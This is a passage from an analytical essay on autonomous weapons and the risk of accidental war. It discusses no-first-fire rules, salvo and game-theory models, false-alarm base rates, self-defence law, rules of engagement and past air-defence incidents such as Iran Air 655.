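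These problems predate autonomous weapons. The CNAS report acknowledges that governments have never been sure whether an opponent's forces were following their leaders' orders. The Forge, an Australian defence publication, cites Iran Air flight 655, an airliner shot down by the American cruiser *Vincennes* in 1988. The United States insisted that it was an accident, while Iran's leaders treated it as deliberate aggression. A human crew launched that missile. After an attack by an autonomous weapon, the state responsible could also say that no person meant to fire at all, and the victim would have to decide whether to believe it.

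### Machines that nobody can call back

The war in Leys's scenario also shows how autonomous weapons could prolong a conflict. The United States sends out a handful of stealthy autonomous submersibles with orders to sink any Chinese navy ship they encounter. Each side then destroys much of the other's satellite communications in the Pacific in the opening days of the war. Two weeks later the United Nations brokers a ceasefire. One of the submersibles, which has no way of learning about the ceasefire, sinks a Chinese cruiser in the Strait of Malacca. American officials have to admit that they cannot call off the others until they restore their satellites, and China breaks off the negotiations.

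The admission may do more harm than the loss of the cruiser. Leys borrows an argument from the economist Thomas Schelling, who held that a threat works only alongside a credible assurance that the harm will stop if the opponent complies. A government that cannot stop its own submersibles cannot give that assurance, however sincerely it wants peace. Leys contrasts the submersibles with the Japanese soldiers who kept fighting on remote islands long after the Second World War. Japan could still make a believable promise of peace because those soldiers were nearly harmless, whereas a submersible can sink a cruiser.

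Armies had this problem long before autonomous weapons. Horowitz and Scharre's CNAS report cites the Battle of New Orleans in the War of 1812, which British and American troops fought because news of a signed peace treaty had not yet reached them.

Whether a no-first-fire rule would have saved the cruiser depends on the version of the rule. A rule covering only the opening shot of a war would have lapsed two weeks earlier. If the rule let a machine answer only fire aimed at itself, the submersible would have had to leave the cruiser alone, but no navy would send submersibles to hunt ships under that restriction. Leys's later idea, a 72-hour timer, fits the case better. If the timer had started when the satellites failed, the submersible would have switched to a defensive setting more than a week before the ceasefire. But it would also have stopped hunting for most of the war, which a navy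 might well refuse to accept.

### Reasons to expect less trouble

A destroyed machine leaves no grieving family, so its owner's government is under less pressure to retaliate. Leys makes this point about the collision in the South China Sea and compares two incidents from 2016. In January, Iran detained ten US Navy personnel in the Persian Gulf, which caused an outcry in the United States. In December, China seized a US Navy submersible drone, and the public reaction was muted. The contrast is suggestive, but it rests on two seizures by different countries, and neither was an armed attack. In war games run by the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg and summarised in The Forge, players also retaliated less severely for lost drones than for lost crewed aircraft.

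The usual reply is that people take bigger risks when they will not bear the consequences, which economists call moral hazard. A commander may send a drone into a disputed zone where they would never send a pilot, and a rival who would never shoot at a pilot may shoot at the drone. The Forge supports this with several real incidents involving drones. However, it relies on analysts' judgements of what Russian and Iranian decision-makers were thinking, and those judgements could be wrong.

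Leys accepts both halves of the argument and concludes that autonomous weapons may make crises over disputed territory "more likely but less dangerous". Whether that is an improvement depends on how large each effect is. If machines doubled the number of crises and halved the chance that each one led to war, the overall risk of war would stay the same. If they tripled the number and still halved the chance, the risk would rise by half. These figures are hypothetical, and nobody seems to have actual estimates.

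The argument that a loss is minor also applies only when a machine is lost. If a patrol boat's gun kills sailors on a frigate, they will leave grieving families.

Another reassuring argument is that autonomy gives leaders an excuse not to fight. In the first of Leys's scenarios, a Russian air defence battery near the Syrian border shoots down a Turkish military jet in Turkey's own airspace, with several prominent politicians aboard. Russia says the battery's autonomous targeting system may have malfunctioned, and nobody can check. Turkey demands American military action under the NATO treaty. The United States would rather not attack Russian forces, and because the shot may have been an accident, it can argue that the treaty does not require a military response and press instead for inspections or a withdrawal of the batteries.

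He admits that leaders might hold the owner responsible anyway and retaliate to protect their credibility. The excuse works best for a government that was already looking for one. In the radar scenario, the same uncertainty about a machine's motives leads to war, and the main difference seems to be that nobody there is trying to avoid it. A cynical government could also attack deliberately and blame the software, although that claim would become less convincing each time.

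A no-first-fire rule would also affect whether rivals accept the excuse that a shot was a malfunction. An unauthorised shot looks much more like a fault if they believe the country has programmed its machines to hold fire, but otherwise it looks like proof that the rule was a lie.

Finally, accidental wars are rare. Shugart points out that few major wars have grown out of close encounters between ships and aircraft, and none of the nuclear false alarms that Altmann and Sauer describe led to war. Both the United States and the Soviet Union received mistaken warnings of nuclear attack multiple times. Sunlight reflected off clouds caused one, and a training tape loaded into the warning system by accident caused another.

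Altmann and Sauer draw the opposite lesson from this record. The alarms ended safely because people double-checked them, and they had time to do so because ballistic missiles take 10 to 30 minutes to arrive and bombers take hours. Autonomous weapons that react in a split second would remove both the people and the time. The record is also too short to be very reassuring. If there had been ten serious alarms, each with a one in ten chance of ending in war, there would still have been about a one in three chance of avoiding war every time. The rarity of accidental wars is therefore good evidence that cautious humans with time to think usually avoid them, but it gives little reason to expect the same of fast machines.

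### The price of taking the first hit

A government could recognize all of these dangers and still refuse to wait, because it expects to lose much of its force in the first few minutes. Altmann and Sauer think that autonomous swarms would increase this fear. Swarms are cheap, risk no soldiers and can attack from many directions at once, which makes them hard to defend against. Altmann and Sauer expect the combination of these features to give an advantage to whoever attacks first, though they don't claim that any one of them would change decisions much.

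At sea, the advantage of firing first has a simple mathematical form. Warships with guns had to wear each other down gradually, but missiles and carrier aircraft strike in pulses, and a single pulse can decide a battle. The U.S. Naval Institute (1991) gives Midway, the carrier battle of 1942, as an obvious case in which an inferior force could prevail by finding and striking the enemy first. Wayne Hughes, a retired US Navy captain who taught at the Naval Postgraduate School, put this into equations that Wills (2022) describes as a standard method of understanding cruise-missile combat. In words, the version that Hughes (1992), in *The Value of Warship Attributes in Missile Combat*, sets out is:

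losses = (attackers × missiles each − defenders × interceptions each) ÷ hits needed

"Missiles each" is the number of well-aimed missiles that each attacking ship fires in one salvo. "Interceptions each" is the number of those missiles that each defending ship can destroy. "Hits needed" is the number of hits it takes to put one ship out of action. Hughes estimates that sinking a ship takes two to four times as much ordnance as putting it out of action.

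In an illustrative example, two equal fleets have four ships each. Each ship fires four missiles per salvo, stops three incoming missiles and is out of action after two hits. The side that fires first sends 16 missiles. The defenders stop 12, and the other four put two ships out of action. The two surviving ships can reply with only eight missiles, and the attackers can stop 12, so the side that fired first loses no ships. Its second salvo then puts the remaining two ships out of action. If both sides had fired at the same moment, each would have lost two ships.

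That result is worrying for anyone planning to shoot second, but small changes to the numbers can reverse it. The table shows the first salvo under different assumptions. The last three rows add pickets, cheap uncrewed boats that the defender posts ahead of its fleet.

| Assumption | Missiles aimed at the four ships | Missiles stopped | Hits | Ships out of action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 16 | 12 | 4 | 2 |
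| Each ship stops four missiles | 16 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Each ship stops only two | 16 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Four pickets stop one missile each | 16 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| The attacker aims four missiles at pickets | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Four pickets stop one each, but the attacker adds four one-missile drones | 20 | 16 | 4 | 2 |

If each ship stops one more missile, the salvo does no damage, and if each stops one fewer, it disables the whole fleet. Hughes warned that results are "very parameter dependent", as quoted in *Effects of lethality on naval combat models* (Armstrong, 2004). He also describes a thesis by T. R. Beall, which found that simple models could reproduce past battles once the analyst knew who had fired, when and how accurately, but that no model, however complex, could do so without that knowledge. The equation can therefore explain why a captain might be afraid to wait, but it can't predict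 whether he would lose.

In its simplest form, the reasoning behind first-blow absorption is that pickets can protect the fleet from the first salvo. In this example, four pickets that stop one missile each are enough to protect the ships. Pickets can also draw fire. If the attacker mistakes them for ships, or decides to clear them first, every missile aimed at a picket is one fewer aimed at the fleet. Diverting four of the 16 missiles saves all four ships, which can then reply at full strength and put two of the attackers, half their fleet, out of action. The side that waited loses a few cheap boats. Pickets also give warning, which makes a crew more likely to stop three missiles rather than two.

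But an attacker who can recognise the pickets will ignore them unless they carry interceptors. The attacker can buy cheap machines too, and in the last row of the table four small drones restore the whole advantage of firing first. Pickets near a rival's fleet may also make the rival more nervous, because its captain cannot know that they are there only to be hit. Hughes treats scouting as crucial to success, and a picket that tracks enemy ships gives its owner the information it would need for a surprise salvo.

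Altmann and Sauer report that some supporters of autonomous weapons argue machines can delay returning fire because they have no instinct for self-preservation. This argument is reasonable for a cheap picket, but much less so for an autonomous vessel that carries a quarter of the fleet's missiles, because its owner has a strong reason to preserve it.

How much a no-first-fire rule disadvantages a navy therefore depends on where the navy puts its missiles. The rule does not apply to crewed ships, and an autonomous vessel with a working link only has to wait for a person to decide whether to fire. If the link is jammed, an autonomous vessel full of missiles may be unable to fire until after the enemy's first salvo. A navy that adopted the rule would do well to keep most of its missiles on crewed ships and use autonomous boats as pickets.

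### How sure each side has to be

The salvo equation assumes an attack, but a real commander has to guess whether one is coming. A small game can model this uncertainty, with two commanders who each choose to hold or fire without knowing what the other will do. The table gives one commander's payoffs, and the other's are the same with the roles reversed. These numbers are also invented. Zero stands for peace, and lower numbers are worse.

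| | The other side holds | The other side fires |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold** | 0 | −10 |
| **Fire** | −4 | −8 |

A side that fires on an opponent that would have held its fire loses 4, because it starts a needless war, though on favourable terms. A side that holds its fire while its opponent fires loses 10. If both fire, each loses 8.

Let *p* be the probability that the other side holds. The average payoff from holding is −10(1 − *p*), and the average payoff from firing is −4*p* − 8(1 − *p*). Holding is better when

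−10(1 − *p*) > −4*p* − 8(1 − *p*)

which simplifies to 6*p* > 2, or *p* > 1/3. With these payoffs, a commander should hold unless he thinks the chance of an attack is greater than two in three.

Suppose expendable pickets take most of the first hit, reducing the loss from being fired on while holding from 10 to 8.5. The condition becomes 4.5*p* > 0.5, or *p* > 1/9, so the commander should hold unless the chance of an attack is greater than eight in nine. If he estimates a 70 per cent chance from his sensor data, he should fire when the loss is 10 and hold when it is 8.5. This gives a numerical example of Leys's later argument that a swarm which can survive a hit can risk waiting for better evidence.

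The loss from a needless war matters just as much. In the original game, if that loss rose from 4 to 8, the threshold would fall from 1/3 to 1/5 even without pickets. Two nuclear powers, for whom any war could be ruinous, should therefore be willing to hold even when fairly suspicious of each other.

A no-first-fire rule could help by raising *p*. If each side believes that the other's machines will hold fire, both have good reason to do the same. But the game has another stable outcome, in which each side expects the other to fire and so fires too, because losing 8 is better than losing 10. A rule that nobody believes leaves both sides in that outcome. Even a rule that everybody believes raises *p* only partly, because it covers the machines but not the humans who can order them to fire.

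The Forge considers a harsher game, the prisoner's dilemma, in which firing is the better choice whatever the other side does. It warns that a rival who thinks human restraint has weakened may strike pre-emptively. The payoffs above become a prisoner's dilemma if firing on a side that holds brings a gain, say +2, instead of a loss of 4. No value of *p* then makes holding worthwhile, and promises about machines are useless. A no-first-fire rule can therefore help only governments that would prefer peace to a successful surprise attack.

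The political scientist Robert Jervis classified such situations by whether attack or defence has the advantage and whether states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Sacks applies this scheme to autonomous weapons. In the worst combination, which Jervis called "doubly dangerous", attack has the advantage and nobody can tell the weapons apart. Sacks thinks secrecy about autonomous weapons is pushing the United States and China into that position. Pickets could reduce the advantage of attacking. A no-first-fire rule is meant to make a defensive weapon recognisable, but rivals can't see the software that would show whether a weapon follows the rule.

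Sacks's own proposal is nearly the opposite. He imagines a naval blockade in which autonomous weapons attack any foreign vessel that comes within a set distance. If the weapons are reliable and the approaching navy knows it, he expects the blockade to be stable, because both sides know exactly what will start the shooting. He therefore wants states to test such weapons openly. If the weapons are unreliable but the other side believes they work, the blockade is a bluff that works only until someone discovers the truth. A state that adopts a no-first-fire rule gives up this kind of deterrent, a disadvantage of waiting that the salvo equation leaves out.

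Leys considers a more extreme version for Korea. Robots near the demilitarized zone would strike North Korean targets automatically if enough troops crossed it, and would cut contact with their American commanders at that moment so that nobody could call them off. In their CNAS report, Horowitz and Scharre doubt that a rival would believe a claim to have built such a system. Leys worries that a computer glitch or a large military exercise could set off a real one. If the sensors misidentified an exercise as an invasion, these robots would start a war, whereas robots under a no-first-fire rule would hold their fire unless the sensors also falsely reported shots.

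## Law and doctrine: telling an attack from a peacetime operation

A commander who thinks an attack is likely may still have no right to fire first. Leys summarises the UN Charter as allowing a state to use force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. He considers the Council's role effectively defunct, so in practice firing on the frigate is legal only if it counts as self-defence.

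No court would rule in time to stop a fight at the reef. Leys thinks the law matters anyway, because lawyers advise commanders on what to deploy, engineers may build legal limits into the software, and a public that believes it has been attacked illegally is more likely to want war.

### What the law counts as self-defence

Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". In 2005 a claims commission on the war between Eritrea and Ethiopia held that local border clashes between small infantry units are not armed attacks, even when soldiers die in them. On that view, a burst of gunfire at a patrol boat would break the law without giving the boat's state a right to go to war. The United States has long taken the broader position that any illegal use of force can justify force in self-defence.

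The response must also be necessary, meaning that nothing milder would stop the attack, and it must be proportionate. Leys follows the Israeli jurist Yoram Dinstein, who judges proportionality by comparing the force, casualties and damage on each side. Once a war has begun, lawyers also use "proportionality" for a different test, which forbids attacks that harm civilians excessively relative to the military advantage they bring. A weapon programmed to pass this wartime test will not necessarily pass the peacetime one.

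The International Court of Justice said in its 2003 *Oil Platforms* judgment, about American attacks on Iranian platforms in the Persian Gulf, that the state claiming self-defence has to prove its case. It called the requirement of necessity "strict and objective".

Whether a state may respond before it is hit is more disputed. Leys borrows three categories from the law professor Ashley Deeks. Anticipatory self-defence responds to an attack that is about to happen, for example when a frigate has locked its radar on a crewed ship and is opening its missile hatches. Pre-emptive self-defence stops a definite plan before it becomes an attack, for example after a state intercepts an order to strike next week. Preventive self-defence addresses a serious threat whose timing is unknown, such as a rival fleet that may one day try to seize the reef.

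According to Leys, most experts accept anticipatory self-defence under the *Caroline* standard. Dinstein rejects preventive force and would allow a state to intercept an attack only once the enemy has committed itself, apparently irrevocably. Thomas Franck, another international lawyer, thought it absurd to make a state wait for a first strike that might be decisive. If the majority is right, a no-first-fire rule is stricter than the law, and a navy that adopted it would forbid its machines to fire in anticipatory self-defence while still allowing its sailors to do so.

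Sailors' authority to shoot back usually comes from unit self-defence, and they rarely apply Article 51 themselves. Unit self-defence lets commanders protect their own ship, aircraft or platoon without waiting for orders, whatever the mission, even in clashes far too small to justify a war.

### Hostile act and hostile intent

Rules of engagement turn these legal ideas into orders. The *Operational Law Handbook 2020*, a reference work for American military lawyers, lists three purposes for them: guiding the use of force, helping with planning, and controlling the transition from peacetime to combat. A no-first-fire rule would serve the last of these purposes for autonomous weapons.

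The American standing rules date from June 2005, and the 2020 handbook still cites them. The Department of Defense (2023) released a copy, with many passages blacked out, in response to a freedom of information request. They rest on two definitions:

- **Hostile act:** an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or other people or property that it has designated for protection.
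- **Hostile intent:** the threat of imminent force against any of them.

Both definitions also cover force, or the threat of it, that would stop American forces from carrying out their mission. In response to either, a unit commander has both the right and the obligation to defend the unit. Under the rules, "imminent" does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous. This is looser than the *Caroline* standard, which requires a threat that leaves "no moment for deliberation".

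An American captain may fire first at a ship that has shown hostile intent. The no-first-fire rule would remove this option from an autonomous weapon, which could fire only in response to hostile acts that involve firing.

The standing rules also limit the response. When time permits, commanders should warn the other side and give it a chance to withdraw. They may use force only while the hostile act or intent continues, and may pursue a retreating attacker only if it remains a threat. This matches the self-defence version of the no-first-fire rule, under which the patrol boat's gun must stop firing once the frigate turns away.

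The American rules on defending others depend on nationality. Unit self-defence covers other American forces nearby, but only the president or the defense secretary can extend protection to foreign forces. A gun following these rules would have to identify the cutter's nationality before defending it.

The definitions do not mention machines that choose their own targets. They give the right of self-defence to a commander, and the patrol boat has none aboard. Its operator cannot exercise the right once the link has dropped. The rules call for an assessment of all the facts known "at the time", and nobody made one, which weakens the argument that the operator exercised the right in advance by setting the gun to automatic.

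Other militaries use the same words differently. The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009), an unclassified guide intended for any country, reports that some states do not regulate self-defence through rules of engagement. For others, "hostile act" and "hostile intent" relate to accomplishing a mission, not to self-defence. So two allied navies could give their patrol boats the same written rule and get different behaviour.

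The drafters wrote a menu of often inconsistent options, with separate entries for warning shots, disabling fire, harassment, shadowing, the use of sensors and how close a unit may come to another. A crewed ship can work through many of these before it shoots to destroy. An uncrewed patrol boat with one gun and a setting for hold or fire cannot use most of them.

Cole and colleagues also report that almost all their reviewers thought real rules of engagement must stay classified. A no-first-fire rule reassures a rival only if the rival knows about it, so a state that adopted one would have to publish at least part of its rules of engagement, which militaries normally keep secret.

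Soldiers also find it hard to judge hostile intent. Gaston (2017) writes that most international soldiers who fired their weapons in Afghanistan did so after an ambush or a roadside bomb, or when facing a speeding suicide bomber at a checkpoint. The checkpoint is the situation most like the reef. A soldier there has a few seconds to decide whether the driver of a speeding car is a bomber or just hasn't seen the sign.

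### Reading an approach

The American rules state that no list of actions can define hostile intent in every case. Commanders have to use their judgement and consider intelligence reports, political and military factors, and what they know of the other side's technology. The rules give examples for encounters at sea, but nearly all of them are redacted in the released copy. The table lists the cues that an operator watching the frigate might weigh.

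| Cue | What a machine can measure | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Course and speed | Closing rate, nearest point of approach, time until the frigate is in range | Whether the captain means to attack, take photographs or make a point |
| Transponder | Whether the frigate is broadcasting its identity and whether this matches the radar track | Why the signal is missing or wrong, since warships often switch theirs off and signals can be faked |
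| Radio replies | Whether anyone answered, and in what words | Whether the speaker is lying, or silence means a wrong channel |
| Fire-control radar | Frequency, pulse pattern and direction of the beam | Whether the crew is aiming, training or trying to intimidate |
| Weapons release | A flash, a fast new radar track, an impact | Whether it was a warning, a test or a shot at somebody else |
| Political context | Very little from aboard the boat | Whether the rival has any reason to attack today |

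A machine measures how fast another vessel is approaching better than any officer could. But that speed means little until someone compares it with how the vessel's navy usually behaves in the area and what its government currently wants. Current AI systems can read news reports and summarise a crisis, so software could in principle take political context into account. However, an autonomous boat without a communications link receives no news, and a military might reasonably hesitate to let a weapon use news reports to decide how readily to treat an approach as hostile.

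Fire-control radar, which aims weapons, is the strongest sign of an attack short of a launch. Leys cites Dinstein's view that an armed attack on a pilot "may be deemed to be in progress" once an enemy missile system has locked on. But a shot does not always follow a lock-on. In December 2018 Japan accused a South Korean destroyer of aiming its fire-control radar at a Japanese patrol aircraft. Neither side fired, though South Korea denied the accusation and the two governments argued for weeks.

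An operator can also test the other side by turning the boat to see whether the frigate follows, or by calling again on another channel. An autonomous boat can do the same, and for longer than a crewed ship, because waiting puts no crew at risk. Markings and broadcasts could add another cue if both sides agreed on what they meant.

### The depth charges around B-59

The practice depth charges used to signal B-59 were harmless, but they produced most of the measurements that an attack would produce. Washington had told Moscow about the signal a few days earlier, but the explanation apparently never reached the submarines. The crew could not radio to ask for an explanation while submerged, and they feared that a world war had already begun.

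In the table's terms, the course of the ships, the explosions and the political context all pointed towards an attack. A good sensor might have shown that the charges were too weak to sink a submarine, but only if its designers had thought of that possibility. Arkhipov reached the right conclusion, but it is hard to know what persuaded him because much of the detail about the argument aboard comes from one crew member's recollections decades later.

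A no-first-fire rule might not have stopped an autonomous submarine in the same position from firing. If its software had registered the charges as fire aimed at itself, the self-defence version of the rule would have allowed it to launch a torpedo in reply. A rule that required serious damage before it could fire would probably have prevented the launch.

### Why most peacetime alarms would be false

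The crew's fear that war had begun also changed what they could infer from an explosion. An explosion is much stronger evidence of an attack when attacks are common than when they are rare, and the difference is larger than most people expect.

Consider a hypothetical classifier that examines every approaching ship or aircraft. It detects 99 per cent of attacks, and it raises a false alarm for only 0.1 per cent of harmless approaches. The chance that an alarm is real is

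real share = (attack rate × 0.99) ÷ (attack rate × 0.99 + harmless rate × 0.001)

where the attack rate is the fraction of approaches that are attacks, and the harmless rate is the rest. The table applies this to a million approaches.

| Attacks among approaches | Attacks detected | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | about 10 | about 1,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99 | about 1,000 | 9% |
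| 1 in 1,000 | 990 | 999 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,900 | 990 | 91% |

Every row uses the same classifier. The first row has so many harmless approaches that even a tiny error rate produces a hundred false alarms for each real one, and a gun that fired on every alarm would be wrong 99 times out of 100.

In the game from the previous section, a commander should hold fire unless the chance of an attack is greater than two in three. In the first three rows, the chance after an alarm is lower than that, so he should hold fire even though an excellent sensor has just signalled an attack. In the last row he should fire. With expendable pickets the threshold was eight in nine (about 89 per cent), and the chance in the last row is only just above it.

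If a second sensor with a classifier of the same quality also raises an alarm, and its errors are completely independent of the first one's, the chance of a real attack in the first row rises from 1 per cent to about 91 per cent. Real sensors are seldom that independent. An airliner that has strayed off course with a broken transponder will look abnormal on both, and a rival who is deliberately feeding false signals to one will try to fool the other.

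Nobody knows the real attack rate at any particular reef, and it changes. It presumably rises in a crisis, but so does the number of harmless approaches that look suspicious, because both sides send more patrols, fly closer and switch off their transponders. A commander who makes the gun more sensitive because of the crisis may be responding mainly to the increase in harmless approaches.

### Wartime settings in peacetime

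A wartime setting assumes the last row of the table, or something beyond it. Civilian ships and airliners mostly avoid a battle zone, and a large share of what remains is hostile. Errors also do less harm. Once the proper American authority has declared a force hostile, units may engage it without first seeing a hostile act or hostile intent. If the gun then misclassifies an enemy warship's routine turn as an attack run, the warship was a lawful target anyway, whereas the same error at a reef in peacetime kills sailors who had every right to be there.

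Test results can hide this problem. On a test range where half of all approaches are simulated attacks, 99.9 per cent of the hypothetical classifier's alarms would be correct. An admiral who saw that figure might well approve the system, even though only 1 per cent of the same software's alarms would be correct on patrol at the reef.

Designers can make the classifier stricter, but it will then miss more attacks. If it detected only 80 per cent of attacks but raised one false alarm per million harmless approaches, about 89 per cent of its alarms would be real even at the lowest attack rate in the table. A navy could hardly accept missing one attack in five on a crewed destroyer, but it might accept that on an expendable uncrewed patrol boat. This is a good reason to give uncrewed vessels stricter peacetime settings than crewed ones.

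The no-first-fire rule is a cruder solution to the same problem. Under it, the gun ignores all alarms about hostile intent and fires only in response to a shot. The base rate still matters, because real shots are also rare in peacetime and software can register one that nobody fired. But a shot has a more distinctive signature than hostile intent, so designers have a better chance of making false alarms very rare.

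### When the machine is wrong

If an autonomous weapon fires at a ship that was not attacking, the weapon's owner cannot excuse the shot as an honest mistake. Leys argues that mistaken self-defence, however reasonable, is not self-defence in international law. The International Court of Justice held in its 1986 Nicaragua judgment that force must be necessary to respond to an armed attack, and it cannot be necessary if no attack happened.

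This standard is stricter than the one in the American rules of engagement, which depends on what the forces knew at the time. An officer could follow those rules, fire on a ship that seemed about to attack, and still put his country in breach of the Charter.

Leys expects autonomous weapons to push the law further towards the objective standard, because investigators can ask a soldier whether she saw someone aiming at her or whether her gun went off by accident, but cannot usefully ask a neural network. If courts look only at what happened, owners will have an incentive to record as much as possible. He thinks this would make it easier to hold states responsible.

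That seems right for a patrol boat that survives the encounter, but it works badly for weapons that destroy themselves. If a Harpy detects a radar lock and dives on the radar, it also destroys any data it stored, unless it has sent a copy elsewhere. In Leys's example, a militant group puts a targeting radar on the roof of a school and lets the Harpy fire the first shot. Israel would then have to justify the strike without the evidence the drone acted on.

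He also describes how a state might limit the consequences of a mistake. The law professor Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts", under which the weapon's owner would pay compensation without accepting moral blame. That could give both governments a way to de-escalate, and there is some precedent for leaders wanting one. After Iran shot down an American drone in June 2019, President Trump suggested that it was a mistake by somebody "loose and stupid".

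The state that owns the weapon could instead claim that it did not use force at all, because a malfunctioning or hacked machine was not acting for it. Leys says only that states would have an interest in making this argument, not that it is correct. The argument looks weak for an ordinary malfunction, because states are responsible for their soldiers even when the soldiers exceed their orders, and it would be strange if states could escape that responsibility by replacing soldiers with software. The argument is stronger for hacking, if the state can prove it, since someone else may have controlled the weapon.

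A no-first-fire rule would simplify the legal position in one respect, because a shot that an operator had explicitly ordered would plainly be the state's own act.

### Attacks on machines and attacks by machines

If the frigate sinks the empty patrol boat, its owner loses property but no people. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations, assumes that an attack on "property or persons" can be an armed attack. Leys is less sure. He suspects that the manual borrows from the law of war, under which equipment is an ordinary target, and that the law on starting wars may be stricter.

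He argues that proportionality allows less force in defence of a machine than of a person. If so, the patrol boat's gun might have to hold its fire against a crewed frigate even after the frigate had fired at it. A state that adopted the shoot-second posture would then be promising a response that the law might not allow.

Heather Roff, another scholar of autonomous weapons, goes further and argues that a state defending itself with these weapons can never satisfy proportionality, because it loses no lives and so has less reason to stop fighting. Leys replies that she is weighing every foreseeable harm of the whole war, whereas lawyers compare the attack with the response. His reply answers her legal argument, but not her worry that such a state has less reason to stop.

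Leys draws on the Nicaragua judgment to question whether a shot that a machine fires without orders is an armed attack. The court held in that case that a state can commit an armed attack by sending armed bands across a border, but not merely by supplying them with weapons. An autonomous weapon might count as a fighter the state has sent or only as a weapon it has supplied. Leys adds that the court has repeatedly suggested that naval mines do not amount to an armed attack.

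This reading stretches the cases. The Nicaragua passage was about arming other people, who then chose how to use the weapons, while a navy that sends out a patrol boat is using its own weapon. In *Oil Platforms* the court expressly left open the possibility that mining a single warship could justify self-defence. Leys expects scepticism and suggests that courts could look at the amount of damage instead. Courts could also treat small attacks by machines the way infantry clashes on the Eritrean border were treated, as illegal acts that call for redress but do not justify a war. This approach would suit a world with many patrol boats and occasional malfunctions, but it might not persuade a government whose sailors had just died.

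The American rules treat seizure differently from sinking. Foreign forces that use force to disrupt the recovery of specified government property at sea commit a hostile act. But if they already have the property, the visible instructions to the commander on the scene are mostly to talk. He should tell them it belongs to the United States, ask for it back, notify his superiors and request guidance. A patrol boat that opened fire on people towing it away would skip all these steps.

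### National rules on firing at drones

Several governments have changed their rules for uncrewed intruders since 2022, mostly to make it easier for crews to fire on them. They rarely publish the full orders and can change them quickly, so their public statements may not match crews' current orders.

Taiwan had promised not to fire the first shot, and it understood a Chinese "first strike" to mean an attack with missiles or artillery. In October 2022 its defence minister, Chiu Kuo-cheng, told legislators that because of China's use of drones, Taiwan would now also count an incursion into its territorial airspace by a Chinese aircraft or drone as a first strike. Under this definition, Taiwan could fire before being fired on without breaking its promise.

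In February 2023, Japan loosened its rules for firing at uncrewed aircraft, after concluding that balloons seen over its territory in earlier years were probably Chinese surveillance balloons. Its forces had previously been allowed to fire at intruding aircraft only in self-defence or to avert an immediate danger. The change also allowed them to fire at uncrewed aircraft, including balloons, to protect people and property on the ground or to keep air routes safe. The stricter limits remained for aircraft with people aboard.

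On NATO's eastern border, Romania passed a law in 2025 that lets its forces shoot down drones that illegally enter its airspace in peacetime. That September, two weeks after Russian drones flew into Poland, Lithuania's parliament gave its army wider authority to do the same.

Of these changes, Taiwan's has the widest implications because it redefines what counts as the first blow. Japan kept the idea of a threat but widened the list of things its forces may protect. Romania and Lithuania treat the intrusion mainly as a matter of policing their own airspace, so they don't have to call it an attack.

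All of them rest on reasoning close to Leys's point that machines are worth less than people. Shooting down a drone kills nobody aboard, so a mistake does less harm and a government can accept weaker evidence. Falling wreckage and stray missiles can still kill people on the ground, and the argument fails entirely if a crew mistakes a piloted aircraft for a drone.

These rules could also conflict with a no-first-fire rule. Suppose two armed autonomous drones are patrolling near Taiwan and a navigation fault takes them across the line. A Taiwanese battery treats the crossing as a first strike and shoots one down. The other drone's software registers the missile as the first shot and fires at the battery, as the defence-of-others version allows. Both governments could truthfully claim to have followed their own rule. A state that wanted to prevent this would have to program its drones to hold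 their fire and leave whenever they might be in someone else's airspace, even after one has been shot down.

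## Case reports: automated air, missile and coastal defences

Warships and air-defence units have used software to find and rank targets for more than 40 years. When they have shot down the wrong aircraft, investigators have sometimes published both what the sensors recorded and what the crew believed. Nearly all of these incidents happened during fighting or within hours of it, so they are imperfect evidence about peacetime patrols. They do show how often the people deciding whether to fire have prevented a mistake and how often they have made one.

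### From detection to launch

In an air-defence system, a radar first detects an object and follows it long enough to work out its course, speed and height, which together form a track. An operator or a program then has to identify the object. One tool is identification friend or foe (IFF), in which the system sends a radio query and the aircraft's transponder replies with a code. Airliners reply in a civilian mode, and military aircraft can also use other modes, some encrypted. A correct encrypted reply is strong evidence of a friend, but a missing reply is only weak evidence of an enemy because friendly transponders break. The software then ranks the objects by how soon each could do harm, assigns a weapon to the most urgent one and calculates when to launch.

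There is often very little time for this. A sea-skimming cruise missile stays below a ship's radar horizon until it is roughly 25 kilometres away. At 300 metres a second it arrives about 80 seconds later, and the ship's interceptor needs part of that time to reach it.

In manual mode, an operator chooses the target and orders the launch. Many systems also have a semi-automatic mode, where the software recommends a target and prepares the weapon but a person must approve the shot. In automatic mode, the crew's last real decision is usually to switch the system on and set its target criteria. Someone is nearly always watching, so automatic mode differs from supervised mode mainly in whether that person has time to stop a shot.

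Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers, covers this whole range. Its crew can write rules specifying which tracks it may engage and how many of the steps it may complete alone. Patriot, the US Army's ground-based missile defence, has a semi-automatic and an automatic mode. The Phalanx gun can complete the whole sequence by itself within seconds.

Crews can also combine settings. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) reports that one of the two Phalanx guns on the cruiser *Vincennes* was broken that day. The other was in automatic mode with "hold fire" on, so it could search for targets by itself but not shoot at them. This combination, which had already existed for years, is a rough physical version of a no-first-fire rule.

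One of the few known cases in which nobody ordered the particular shot involved a Phalanx without the hold. In February 1991 an Iraqi coastal battery launched a missile at the American battleship *Missouri*, which released chaff, a cloud of metal strips, as a decoy. The Phalanx on a nearby frigate, *Jarrett*, was in automatic mode and fired at the chaff, and several rounds hit *Missouri*. The British destroyer *Gloucester* shot down the missile after an officer spent much of a minute deciding whether the blip on his screen was a missile or a returning American bomber. He judged correctly but could not fully explain afterwards how he had known.

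### Iran Air 655

The rules of engagement that *Vincennes* followed in the Persian Gulf had been revised after another American ship failed to fire on an attacker. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the frigate *Stark* with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. *Stark* never fired, and its Phalanx was on standby. The revised rules stressed that commanders did not have to be shot at before responding, as Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the Department of Defense inquiry. The deaths on *Stark* were a strong argument for this policy, which is almost the opposite of a no-first-fire rule.

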